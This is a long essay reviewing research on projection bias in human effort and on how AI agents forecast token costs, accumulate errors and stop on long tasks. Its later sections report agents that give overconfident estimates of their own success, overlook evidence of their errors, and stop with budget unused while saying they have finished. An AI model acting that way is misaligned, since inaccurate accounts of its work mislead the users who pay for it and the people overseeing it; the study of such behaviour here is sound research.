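In 2019 Kaufmann registered an experiment to separate tiredness from learning. Participants do the same kind of counting task in three sessions. One group does a light session followed by a heavy one, and the other does the heavy session first. By the end of the second session, both groups have done the same total amount of work and had the same chance to learn about the task, but the group that has just finished the heavy session should be more tired. Both groups then say how much extra work they would do right away and how much in the third session.

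For example, suppose the tired group would do 10 more tasks now and the less tired group 30. Both groups will begin the third session rested and with the same required work, so without projection bias they should sign up for the same amount on average. If the tired group signs up for 24 tasks and the other group for 30, a 20-task gap in present willingness has produced a 6-task gap in choices about the future. The ratio of the second gap to the first, 0.3, is a direct estimate of the bias. Present bias doesn't affect this comparison, because both groups are choosing work for the same later date.

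The design fails if the heavy session doesn't make people less willing to work. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists this among the assumptions, and Kaufmann planned a pilot to measure willingness after 10, 40 and 70 tasks. The two groups may also form different beliefs about the task even if they do equal work. Someone who judges the task mainly by her latest session would think worse of it after a heavy one, even if she were no longer tired. Asking both groups again at the start of the third session, before they do any work, would help, because a gap caused by tiredness should have closed by then, while one caused by different beliefs should remain.

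By September 2019, the plan was for about 150 participants in the main experiment and 50 in the pilot. Kaufmann does not appear to have published any results. Kaufmann's list of publications and working papers, which runs to 2025, includes the theoretical model but no report of the experiment.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Someone who plans six hours of work and stops after three may have learned something, or she may have one of three biases. The most familiar is the planning fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that scientists and writers underestimate how long projects will take, even after missing many schedules (quoted in Parker et al.). In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), students also finished their theses later than they had predicted.

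| Explanation | Direction of forecast errors | Does the forecast depend on the present state? | What happens after rest? | Does commitment help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased learning | None on average, over many independent tasks | Only if the state carries information about the task | The revised plan stays as it was | No, because it stops her from acting on what she learns |
| Planning fallacy | She expects the task to take too little time or effort | No | She is as optimistic as before | Not with the forecast, and it can tie her to an overambitious plan |
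| Present bias | None if she knows about her bias; otherwise she expects to do more than she will | No, what matters is whether the work is now or later | Immediate work is still unappealing | Yes, judged by her earlier plans |
| Projection bias | When rested, she expects to do too much later; when tired, she underestimates what she will do once rested | Yes | The ambitious plan returns | It hurts within one session but can help over many |

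Projection bias, unlike the planning fallacy, depends on the worker's present state, and looking at the effect of rest helps to tell it apart from present bias. A worker with projection bias is most eager to start in the morning, when rest has made the work feel easy, whereas a worker with present bias is reluctant to start whenever the work is immediate.

Projection bias and present bias can be hard to separate in practice. People who are already tired when they choose between working now and working next week have a good reason to prefer next week, and an experimenter could mistake this for present bias. An online experiment on the AEA RCT Registry is designed to show how projection bias can distort measurements of time preference in this way, by having people choose at different stages of required work. *Times Are Changing* (2022) treats misjudging one's future impatience as separate from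 misjudging how one will value things, so a person may make either mistake without the other.

It is also unclear how much of a shrinking plan present bias could explain. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had people divide 360 rows of counting between two weeks. When each choice had a 10% chance of taking effect, as is usual in such experiments, the estimated weight on the future was 0.895. It fell to 0.281 when the choice was certain to take effect. If the lower figure is closer to how people behave at work, present bias alone could produce very large gaps between plans and effort.

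Commitment is a less reliable test. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found that people with more present bias over effort were more likely to want a binding commitment, as the theory predicts. But wanting a commitment does not mean it will help. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) found that deadlines did not increase the number of tasks students completed, and that students were overconfident about finishing. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2026) repeated Ariely and Wertenbroch's well-known study of how deadlines reduce procrastination and did not get the same results. A deadline can fail for several reasons, including that the task was not worth finishing.

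### How strong the evidence on effort is

Projection bias has much better support for food and cravings than for effort. Kaufmann lists experiments on hunger, thirst, sexual arousal and cravings for a heroin substitute, but only one on effortful tasks, by Augenblick and Rabin. Adults have been hungry and full thousands of times, so inexperience with hunger can't explain why office workers choose the wrong snack for next week. Inexperience could explain the errors in the counting experiments, because the participants had never done the work before.

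Kaufmann also lists Acland and Levy's (2015) study of predicted gym attendance, which is closer to effort than food is. Its support for the bias is now doubtful. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch report that März (2019) reanalysed the data with a more suitable method and found that the behaviour change people had supposedly mispredicted was absent. As of late 2026, neither of the two main effort experiments appears to have a published direct replication.

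The best evidence on effort also concerns the less important half of Kaufmann's account. Augenblick and Rabin found that people who had just worked signed up for less future work, and in Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's cleanest result, tired people underestimated rested workers. This supports Beth's pessimism in the evening. But Anna and Alice's overambitious plans require rested people to underestimate their own later tiredness. The main evidence for that is the 30% overestimate, which shrinks to 8% when the comparison is with workers who made no prediction.

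None of these experiments tested whether projection bias makes people abandon a task. Bisin and Hyndman's study came closer in that it paid students only for tasks they finished, but it did not vary how tired they were when they planned. A direct test would offer a single reward for completing several hours of work and record people's estimates of the remaining effort as they tired. It would then check whether those who gave up did so in the first half, as Kaufmann's model predicts when the work becomes steadily more unpleasant.

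## What could rise like fatigue in an agent that has no body?

Anna plans too many hours because studying becomes more unpleasant as she tires, and she underestimates how much more. An agent has no body to tire, but the price of each step, the chance of a mistake and the remaining budget all change over a long run. For one of these to act like tiredness in Kaufmann's model, it would have to make further work predictably more burdensome as the run goes on. The agent would also need to be able to observe the change, because it can't base a forecast on a present state it knows nothing about. And it would need a reason to avoid the burden, or the burden wouldn't affect when it stops.

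### The price of a step

A language model has no memory of the previous turn, so the harness resends the whole context each time. The model therefore processes more text on each turn than on the one before.

Suppose the first turn reads 10,000 tokens and each later turn adds 2,000. The hundredth turn then reads 208,000, and the whole run reads

100 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 10.9 million tokens

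The agent reads 2.95 million tokens in the first fifty turns and 7.95 million in the last fifty, although it adds the same amount of new text in each half. Someone who multiplied the number of tokens read in the first turn by a hundred would expect a total of 1 million, less than a tenth of the actual 10.9 million.

Caching makes rereading cheaper. If the context begins with the same text as on the previous turn, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charges much less for those tokens. The table assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one.

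| Turn | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 12,600 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 22,600 |
| All 100 turns | 10.9 million | 1.28 million |

Caching cuts the bill by almost nine-tenths, but the price of a turn still rises more than sevenfold between the second turn and the last. The first turn is unusually expensive because the cache is still empty. If the agent forecasts the total cost by multiplying the current turn's price by a hundred, the size of its error depends heavily on when it makes the forecast. The first turn's price gives 1 million, only about a fifth too low, while the second turn's gives 300,000, less than a quarter of the true cost.

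These sums leave out the tokens the model writes. Written tokens cost more than read ones, but their number need not grow with the context, so including them would make the rise less steep. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with eight models on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens still made up most of the cost, even with caching.

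Bai and colleagues divided each run of one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into setup, exploration, fixing, validation and closing out. Rereading cached text was the largest cost in all five phases. They also traced a single run of 31 turns, in which the cost of rereading rose steadily but the total cost of each turn rose and fell. The first turn was expensive because the model wrote out a plan, and turn 23 was expensive because the model ran tests that returned a lot of new text. An agent that predicted future costs from its latest turn would guess too high after a large test run and too low after a small edit. Anna's tiredness rises more smoothly, so her morning forecasts all err in the same direction.

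The price of a step thus rises on average, but the agent doesn't automatically know that price. The provider counts the tokens, and the agent sees the count only if the harness writes it into the context, although it could make a rough estimate from the length of its history. Its instructions and training determine whether it has any reason to keep the price down.

### The chance of a mistake

When an agent has to repeat failed steps, mistakes add to its work. A step takes 1.05 attempts on average if each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, and 1.67 if each succeeds 60% of the time. If the error rate rose during a run, each further step would therefore take more work to complete, even if the work per attempt stayed the same.

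Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models become more error-prone over the course of a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this comparison, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the result.

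To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, apparently because of the length of the context, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. But as the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. The researchers call this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

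Unlike fatigue, which depends on how much work a person has done, self-conditioning depends on how many mistakes the agent has made. Anna would tire even if she answered every practice question correctly, but a large model whose earlier answers were all correct hardly got worse over 100 turns. Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

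Reasoning doesn't always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and asked them to check it and then solve the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 52% to 18%. The stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six percentage points on any of the four competition sets, and nothing on some. These models saw a wrong solution to the same problem they had to solve, whereas models in Sinha and colleagues' task had to look up a new word each turn. Past mistakes may therefore do more harm when an agent retries a failed step than when it moves on to the next one.

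It is harder to tell on realistic tasks whether errors become more likely as a run goes on. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks step by step. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply once the task passed a certain length, which was very short for web tasks and longer for databases and operating systems. Planning errors and lost information accounted for many of the failures. In one example, an agent shopping for new goods set the right filter but added a refurbished item to the cart many pages later, although the instruction to buy new was still in its context.

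This lapse resembles a tired shopper's, but she can feel herself losing concentration, while an agent may have no sign that it has stopped attending to an instruction. Success can also drop on longer tasks even when the later steps are no harder. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and can't correct its errors will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks but only about 13% of forty-step tasks.

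Some evidence seems to show the opposite of fatigue. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes from data from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls the longer it has been working. The data compare success on tasks of different lengths, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a comparison cannot show whether the risk rises or falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After thirty minutes, agents have failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the remaining runs are on easy ones and the average risk falls to about 1.5%, even though the risk has not changed for either kind of task. The average could also fall this way while the risk rises within every task.

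Zhao then tested two open reasoning models on the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on those steps when the task had twice as many steps in total. The main cause was the longer lists of data in the prompt. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) contains a similar result on agent tasks for one model, GLM-4.5 Air, which failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. The paper presents this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate any.

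If a long assignment is harder for an agent from the first step, the resemblance to fatigue weakens. Anna starts the day rested however much work is on her list, and she is misled because the work feels easy early on. An agent that struggles from the first turn has no easy start to project onto later work.

When errors do build up, agents often have enough evidence to notice them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent that overlooks its errors will not stop because the work has become error-prone, though it may stop because it believes it has finished.

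### A shrinking budget

A run with a fixed budget has less of it left after every turn, but this scarcity doesn't mean that each turn uses more of the budget than the last. If a person with £100 buys a £1 bus ticket every day, the hundredth ticket costs the same as the first, even though it leaves her with nothing.

Each remaining token becomes more valuable if the budget turns out to be too small for the task. But a good planner would not expect tokens to become more valuable during the run. A planner who expected that would save tokens now until they were worth the same early and late in the run. Their value would then rise only after bad news, such as an unexpected test failure. Anna can't keep her tiredness from rising by planning better, because the sixth hour of study will be harder than the first however she arranges the day.

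An agent can easily see its budget shrinking if the harness displays it, and it has a reason to care, since work that is unfinished when the budget runs out may be worthless. So a shrinking budget could well influence when an agent stops, as could a mistaken belief that the context is nearly full. But an agent that does less because little of its budget is left has not necessarily mispredicted anything.

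### Where the comparison with fatigue fails

Agents sometimes say they are tired. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait and get two. Agents running on eight older models could take a small reward at any of twenty steps or wait for a larger one. In about 14,000 of 84,540 runs, the agent took the small reward. It gave fatigue, boredom or accumulated effort as the main reason in 10.6% of the classifiable cases, and in 19.7% of those where it took the reward near the end.

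In this experiment, agents waited by writing another short line of text. The reasons they gave depended on the character the researchers had assigned them. Agents playing children mostly described cravings, while those playing older people mostly weighed costs and benefits. Models learn from human writing, in which people who have waited a long time often say they are weary, so models can give such reasons without feeling anything.

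In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. According to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*, the pattern for "desperate" became active when the model recognised that it had used much of its computing budget, and the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient. A pattern like this could affect when an agent stops, whether or not the agent feels desperate. A trained habit of finishing early could have the same effect without one, so stopping early is not by itself evidence that an agent feels effort.

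A second difference is that Anna feels the effort of her own studying, while an agent's user pays for its tokens, even when the run fails. In Kaufmann's model, the person who decides whether to stop also feels the effort. Anthropic's three-agent system for building the video game maker cost more than twenty times as much as a single agent given the same request. The developer found the result clearly better, but also found the system slow and expensive and began simplifying it. The bill didn't affect the agents, and they would consider it only if their training or instructions made them.

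Rest also works differently, because Anna needs a night's sleep, while a harness can clear a full context between one turn and the next. If it had done so after turn 50 in the earlier example and restarted from 10,000 tokens, the agent would have read 5.9 million tokens over the hundred turns without caching, instead of 10.9 million. But the agent must write a handoff note before the reset, and its successor loses anything the note leaves out. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that clearing the context removes both the record of a failed attempt and the diagnosis of why it failed.

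A reset also leaves earlier mistakes in place outside the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let another model continue. In some runs they changed the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong one in the system. The new model then got 44% of the next targets right, versus 50% when they left the history alone. When they instead added an honest note about the mistake, it got 66% right, versus 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. A reset therefore removes the burden of rereading at once, but it may undo little of the harm from past errors.

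An agent's work can also become easier as it goes on. By the middle of a run, it may have written a test script, found the relevant files and made notes on what failed. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, and those that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type. They could be learning within the run, or some agents could just be good at fixing certain errors. If the work does get easier, projection bias would make an agent plan too little work rather than too much.

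Finally, Alice knows that her application will take six hours and misjudges only how unpleasant those hours will be, but an agent often can't know how much work lies ahead. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem several times, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Expert ratings of difficulty also predicted token use poorly, since 6.7% of the problems rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An agent that raises its estimate halfway through may simply have learned how large the task is. Not knowing this at the start could also explain why agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use.

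### Why a body may not be necessary

The best reply to these objections is that the formula for projection bias requires only a disutility that depends on the agent's present state and a forecast that gives that state too much weight, with no term for a body.

If we replace unpleasantness with tokens, the formula reproduces Alice's behaviour in the hundred-turn run without caching. With α = 0.5, the agent at first predicts that the job will use 5.95 million tokens, halfway between the true 10.9 million and the 1 million it would use if every turn were like the first. After thirty turns, it predicts that the remaining seventy will use 7.3 million, because its current turn uses far more tokens than the first did.

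Suppose the finished job is worth 7 million tokens to the user, and the agent is instructed to continue only while the job seems worth the tokens still needed to finish it. The agent reads 400,000 tokens over sixteen turns and gives up. Like Alice, it is right to stop, since finishing would take another 10.5 million. It feels nothing, and it takes token use into account only because it was instructed to.

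This answers the objection about feelings. It also answers the objection about who pays, provided a developer or user has given the agent a reason to economise. Kaufmann's model can accommodate resets too, because it already allows for recovery overnight. An agent with a full context might overestimate the cost of work it will do after a reset, as Beth does in the evening. The other two objections are more serious. If costs fall during a run, the bias cannot produce an overambitious plan, and if nobody could have known the cost at the start, a low first estimate may not be due to bias. Whether these objections apply depends on the task, so the model could fit some runs and not others.

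The reply also depends on an agent's present state affecting its forecasts, which it may not. Anna can't look up how tired she will be at three o'clock, but an agent that knows the token counts of its first few turns could work out the counts for later turns with simple arithmetic. On the other hand, Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong solution in the context biased new answers towards it even when the models were told it was wrong. The figures in an agent's current context might bias its forecasts in the same way, although the experiment tested problem-solving rather than predictions of token use.

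## Do agents underestimate at the start what a task will cost?

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens a task will use, both before and during the task. Anna makes the same kind of error about her afternoon, but the details of the agents' forecasts fit overconfidence better than projection bias. There is little evidence that low forecasts lead agents to plan too much.

### Forecasts made before starting

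In their study of 500 software problems, Bai and colleagues also had agents on all eight models predict their own token use. The agents could use their usual tools to look through the code and run the existing tests, but they had to finish with an estimate instead of a fix. They estimated input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, separately. Each model made three predictions per problem, which the researchers compared with the tokens used in four real runs of the same problem.

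For every model, most predictions were too low, and the predictions were only loosely related to actual token use. The highest correlation (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none) was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. The highest for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2. Correlations rose with each newer version of Claude Sonnet, so later models may forecast better.

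Spending more on a prediction didn't reliably improve it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. Sonnet 4.5 made better predictions while spending about a third as much on predicting as on the task.

The underestimates were largest for input tokens. Predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. Because rereading makes input grow during a run, an agent that expected every turn to be like the first would underestimate the total. So would an agent that ignored rereading or expected to take fewer turns than it did. The agents also underestimated their output tokens, which projection bias wouldn't explain if output stayed level from turn to turn.

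The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which could have influenced the predictions. Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably. The underestimates grew, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. If anything, the example seems to have raised the predictions.

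Some of the gap could come from the prompt, which didn't specify whether the agent should estimate the average or the most likely token count. Because a few runs use several times the usual number of tokens, even an unbiased agent that gave the most likely count would underestimate more often than overestimate.

The 500 predictions may also share a single mistake. The agents began each forecast with no record of how many tokens their earlier runs had used, so they could not learn from earlier underestimates. If a model is wrong about how many tokens a typical run takes, it will be wrong on all 500 problems, and those errors would count as one mistake rather than 500 independent ones.

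### Forecasts repeated during a run

Lin and colleagues collected forecasts at every stage of a task, because a forecast made only at the start can't show whether the error changes with the agent's state. They first had an agent do the task without forecasting and logged the tokens it used on each turn. They then gave the same model the record of the first turn and asked it to estimate, as a range, how many more tokens it would need. The model could also answer that the task was impossible within the budget. They repeated this with the record of the first two turns, and so on until only the last turn remained.

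Suppose a run used 400, 300 and 500 tokens on its three turns. The correct forecast of the tokens remaining is 800 after the first turn and 500 after the second. The researchers collect the forecasts after the run is over, so they can check each range against what the agent went on to use, and the tokens used for forecasting don't count towards the task's total.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four settings. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, Search-R1 consists of questions that may need several searches, and SWE-bench of real software problems. In Warehouse, the agent runs a simulated electronics company with limited money, time and storage space. The table gives the percentage of ranges that contained the true remaining cost, counting only cases where the agent succeeded.

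| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Gemini and Qwen underestimated most often, and the two Claude models came closest to an even split between low and high misses.

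Projection bias is a less likely explanation in Lin and colleagues' study than in Bai and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens on each turn, so the agents didn't have to predict rereading, the part of token use that rises most predictably.

Overestimates became more common later in the run, though they remained the minority. This partly fits projection bias, which should make forecasts too low at the start and more accurate as the present comes to resemble the rest of the task. But in a single session with steadily rising costs, like Alice's, the bias never produces an overestimate. The shift may also be arithmetic, since a forecast made when only 50 tokens remain can be too low by at most 50 but too high by any amount.

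Lin and colleagues also checked whether the models' judgments improved during a run, using their verdicts on whether the agent could still finish within the budget rather than their cost ranges. They scored each model on how well it identified both possible and impossible cases, first with only the verdicts it gave just after the first turn and then with those from all turns. The score was higher with all turns included in 14 of the 20 combinations and lower in the other 6. Gemini's rose by 21.9 points in Sokoban, while Qwen's fell by 12.5 points on SWE-bench. The comparison is rough because a long run contributes many later verdicts but only one from the first turn.

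Alice's estimates of her remaining effort become steadily more accurate as she works. The models' verdicts changed too, but didn't reliably become more accurate, and many models were slow to identify failing runs.

In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a simple rule that assumes the average use per turn so far will continue. If the company has spent $200,000 in 4 of 11 turns, the rule predicts that it will spend $50,000 on each of the remaining 7, or $350,000 more. The agents' forecasts of storage space were usually more accurate than the rule's, especially early on, but the results for money were mixed.

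The company begins with an empty warehouse, so its average use of space in the first few turns poorly predicts later use. The agents seem to have anticipated some of the change. This is evidence against complete projection (α = 1), but an agent with a weaker bias could still forecast well enough to beat the rule.

Within each setting, weaker models were more optimistic. Lin and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. A model that predicts its first attempt will work leaves the tokens for failed attempts out of its estimate, and weaker models fail more often. Projection bias gives no particular reason to expect this pattern.

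Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, however. The models had to predict how many tokens they would need to finish, but the count of overestimates and underestimates appears to include failed runs, where the prediction was compared with the tokens an agent used without finishing. Bai and colleagues' agents generally used more tokens on the problems that all eight models failed than on those that all eight solved. Since weaker models fail more often, their forecasts could look more optimistic even if they judged successful runs as well as stronger models did.

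Training improved the forecasts, but mostly for the kind of task used in training. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to forecast in one setting and tested them in another, the models reached only 17–36% of their original score.

### How much better could the forecasts be?

A poor forecast is weak evidence of a poor forecaster if nobody could have predicted what the run would cost. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical program on records of finished runs and compared its forecasts with the agents' own. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by agents running on six models. They counted all the tokens the provider billed, including those for rereading, so the agents had to predict a cost that rises during a run.

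The table gives the average size of the error, in tokens, for GPT-5.4 on real software problems. The constant guess is the median for other tasks at the same stage.

| | Total cost, before starting | Remaining cost, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Trained program | 144,000 | 80,000 |
| Constant guess | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Average actual cost | 475,600 | 286,300 |

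Before a task started, the program predicted its cost only slightly better than the agent did. On the same problems, three of the other five models predicted their own costs better than the program did. Much of the error in early forecasts may therefore come from how unpredictable the runs are.

During the run, the program was much more accurate than the agent, whose forecast barely beat the constant guess even though it could see everything it had done so far. The other models had the same difficulty. On these problems, the agents' average errors were 12–22% smaller than the constant guess's before starting, but only 2–13% smaller during the run. Projection bias would suggest the opposite, because an agent partway through a task is closer to its future states and should misjudge them less.

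The program's most useful information for predicting the remaining cost included the size of the latest call to the model, the number of items left on the agent's plan, and the number of recent calls without progress. So a forecast that depends on the agent's present state isn't necessarily biased.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the agents for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. On tasks that agents ran repeatedly, the ranges they gave before starting contained it 52.7% of the time, and the ranges they gave during the run for the remaining cost did so 77.0% of the time. The program's ranges were about twice as wide at the start and contained the true figure 82.0% of the time. We can't tell from the error sizes or these percentages whether the agents guessed too low or too high, but ranges this narrow are a sign of overconfidence.

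### Confidence about succeeding

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents running on three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after seeing the finished code. The estimating agent could read the files but not change them.

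| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

All three models were far too confident before the work began. Gemini estimated its success rate at 99% before starting and 77% after seeing the finished code, but it succeeded 22% of the time. An agent this confident has little reason to set aside tokens for failed attempts, so overconfidence could also explain low forecasts of token use. Kaddour and colleagues did not test this, because they did not ask for such forecasts.

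Confidence fell during the work and rose again once the code was finished. Some fall would be reasonable, since the models started out too confident. But average confidence at each point differed by no more than five percentage points between successful and failed runs. It should have fallen more in the failed runs if the agents had been learning which runs were in trouble. Claude's confidence fell more in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in the failed ones. By the last check, it was below Claude's real success rate.

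The agents were predicting success rather than effort, but these estimates look more like projection bias than anything in the cost forecasts does. Like Beth's, they depended on how far the work had progressed and hardly at all on how it would turn out. A simpler explanation is that the instructions for the estimates made during the work included looking for signs of confusion, and a longer record usually contains more of them.

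The wording of the question also had a large effect. When Kaddour and colleagues told the agent reviewing the finished code to look for bugs, its average confidence fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. To measure the effect of an agent's state, an experimenter would therefore have to ask the same question at every stage.

### Do low forecasts lead to large plans?

A low forecast makes Anna plan too much, but it would affect an agent the same way only if the agent used it to decide how much to take on. In the four forecasting studies, the agents' plans did not depend on their forecasts. Most of the tasks, such as fixing a single software problem, also gave them little choice about how much to do.

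Developers' accounts of open-ended projects are more informative about the size of plans. In a later version of the system that built Anthropic's video game maker, the engineer found that the coding agent attempted too little without a planner. Given only the short request, it started building without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features than it did with a planner.

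The planner and the coding agent both ran on Claude models. If these models planned too much because they underestimated what a task would take, the coding agent should also have taken on too much when it worked alone. This is one engineer's account, and it doesn't give the number of features in each version, but it suggests that the sixteen-feature plan came from the planner's instructions to be ambitious.

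An earlier post, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025), describes something closer to Anna's mistake. It reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 fell short when asked to build a copy of the claude.ai website, partly because it tended to attempt more or less the whole application at once. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, says that agents with this habit leave a feature half-built or use up their context before they reach a good place to stop.

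The two findings are compatible, because an agent can aim for a modest application and still try to build all of it in one session. An agent might attempt too much because it underestimates how much context each feature will take, or because it starts writing without making any estimate. In the website example, the user had chosen the size of the project, so the agent's mistake was how it divided the work.

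Anthropic solved this by having one agent break the specification into a list of tasks and another build one feature at a time. This would help whether the original agent had made a bad forecast or none at all, so its success doesn't show whether a bad forecast caused the problem.

There is strong evidence that agents underestimate the cost of software tasks, and reasonably good evidence that they do so in the other settings Lin and colleagues tested. The evidence that agents plan too much is anecdotal and mixed, and none of it shows that low forecasts are the cause. An experiment could test the connection by letting agents choose how many features to build, with a fixed reward for each finished feature and a stated price per token. Half of the agents would also receive accurate figures for what similar features had cost. If low forecasts lead to large plans, the agents given these figures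 should choose fewer features than the others.

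## Do agents abandon large tasks while budget remains, and what sets off the stop?

Agents often stop with much of their budget unused, and on very large tasks they sometimes leave most of the work undone. They usually stop just after handing in work, and usually say they have finished. This is hard to reconcile with projection bias, in which a worker stops because finishing has come to seem like too much effort. The stops on very large tasks fit the bias better, but nobody recorded how much effort those agents expected the remaining work to take.

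### How often agents stop early

Agents chose to end 65.6% of the AutoLab runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. Zheng and colleagues also analysed 1,517 public runs on FrontierSWE, a set of 34 software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Of these runs, 77.4% ended before the limit, after a median of 53% of the allowed time. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, so a few of these runs may have crashed. But in 98.5% of the runs that ended early, the agent had submitted work for grading shortly before the end, within a period equal to 5% of the budget.

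Both benchmarks grade the work that agents submit along the way and keep the best score, so an agent loses no points by continuing to work. Some models nearly always stop early on AutoLab, and others rarely do. The last column of the table shows how fast each model's score rose while it was working, in points per full time budget. The rate can exceed 100, the maximum score, because the fastest runs lasted only a fraction of the budget.

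| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Points gained per budget of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 59.9 |

Gemini and GPT-5.5, the two models that stopped earliest, made the fastest progress while they worked. This is partly because every model progresses faster at the start of a run. But even between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini's progress ranked first and GPT-5.5's third. Their early stops therefore can't be explained by the tasks being harder for them than for the other models.

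### Comparing runs at the same moment

Hard tasks, weak models and more elapsed time could all make stopping more likely, so Zheng and colleagues compared runs that stopped with runs that continued only if they used the same model on the same task and were in the same 2.5% of the budget. On a two-hour task, that is three minutes. If one of three GLM-5.2 runs stops in that window and the other two continue, the task, the model and the elapsed time can't explain the difference.

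Zheng and colleagues found that the longer an agent had gone without improving its score, the less likely it was to stop, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agents gave up when they were stuck. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement lowered the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. This pattern reflected how recently the agent had submitted any work. Among runs that had submitted work equally recently, neither a recent improvement nor the current score predicted which would stop.

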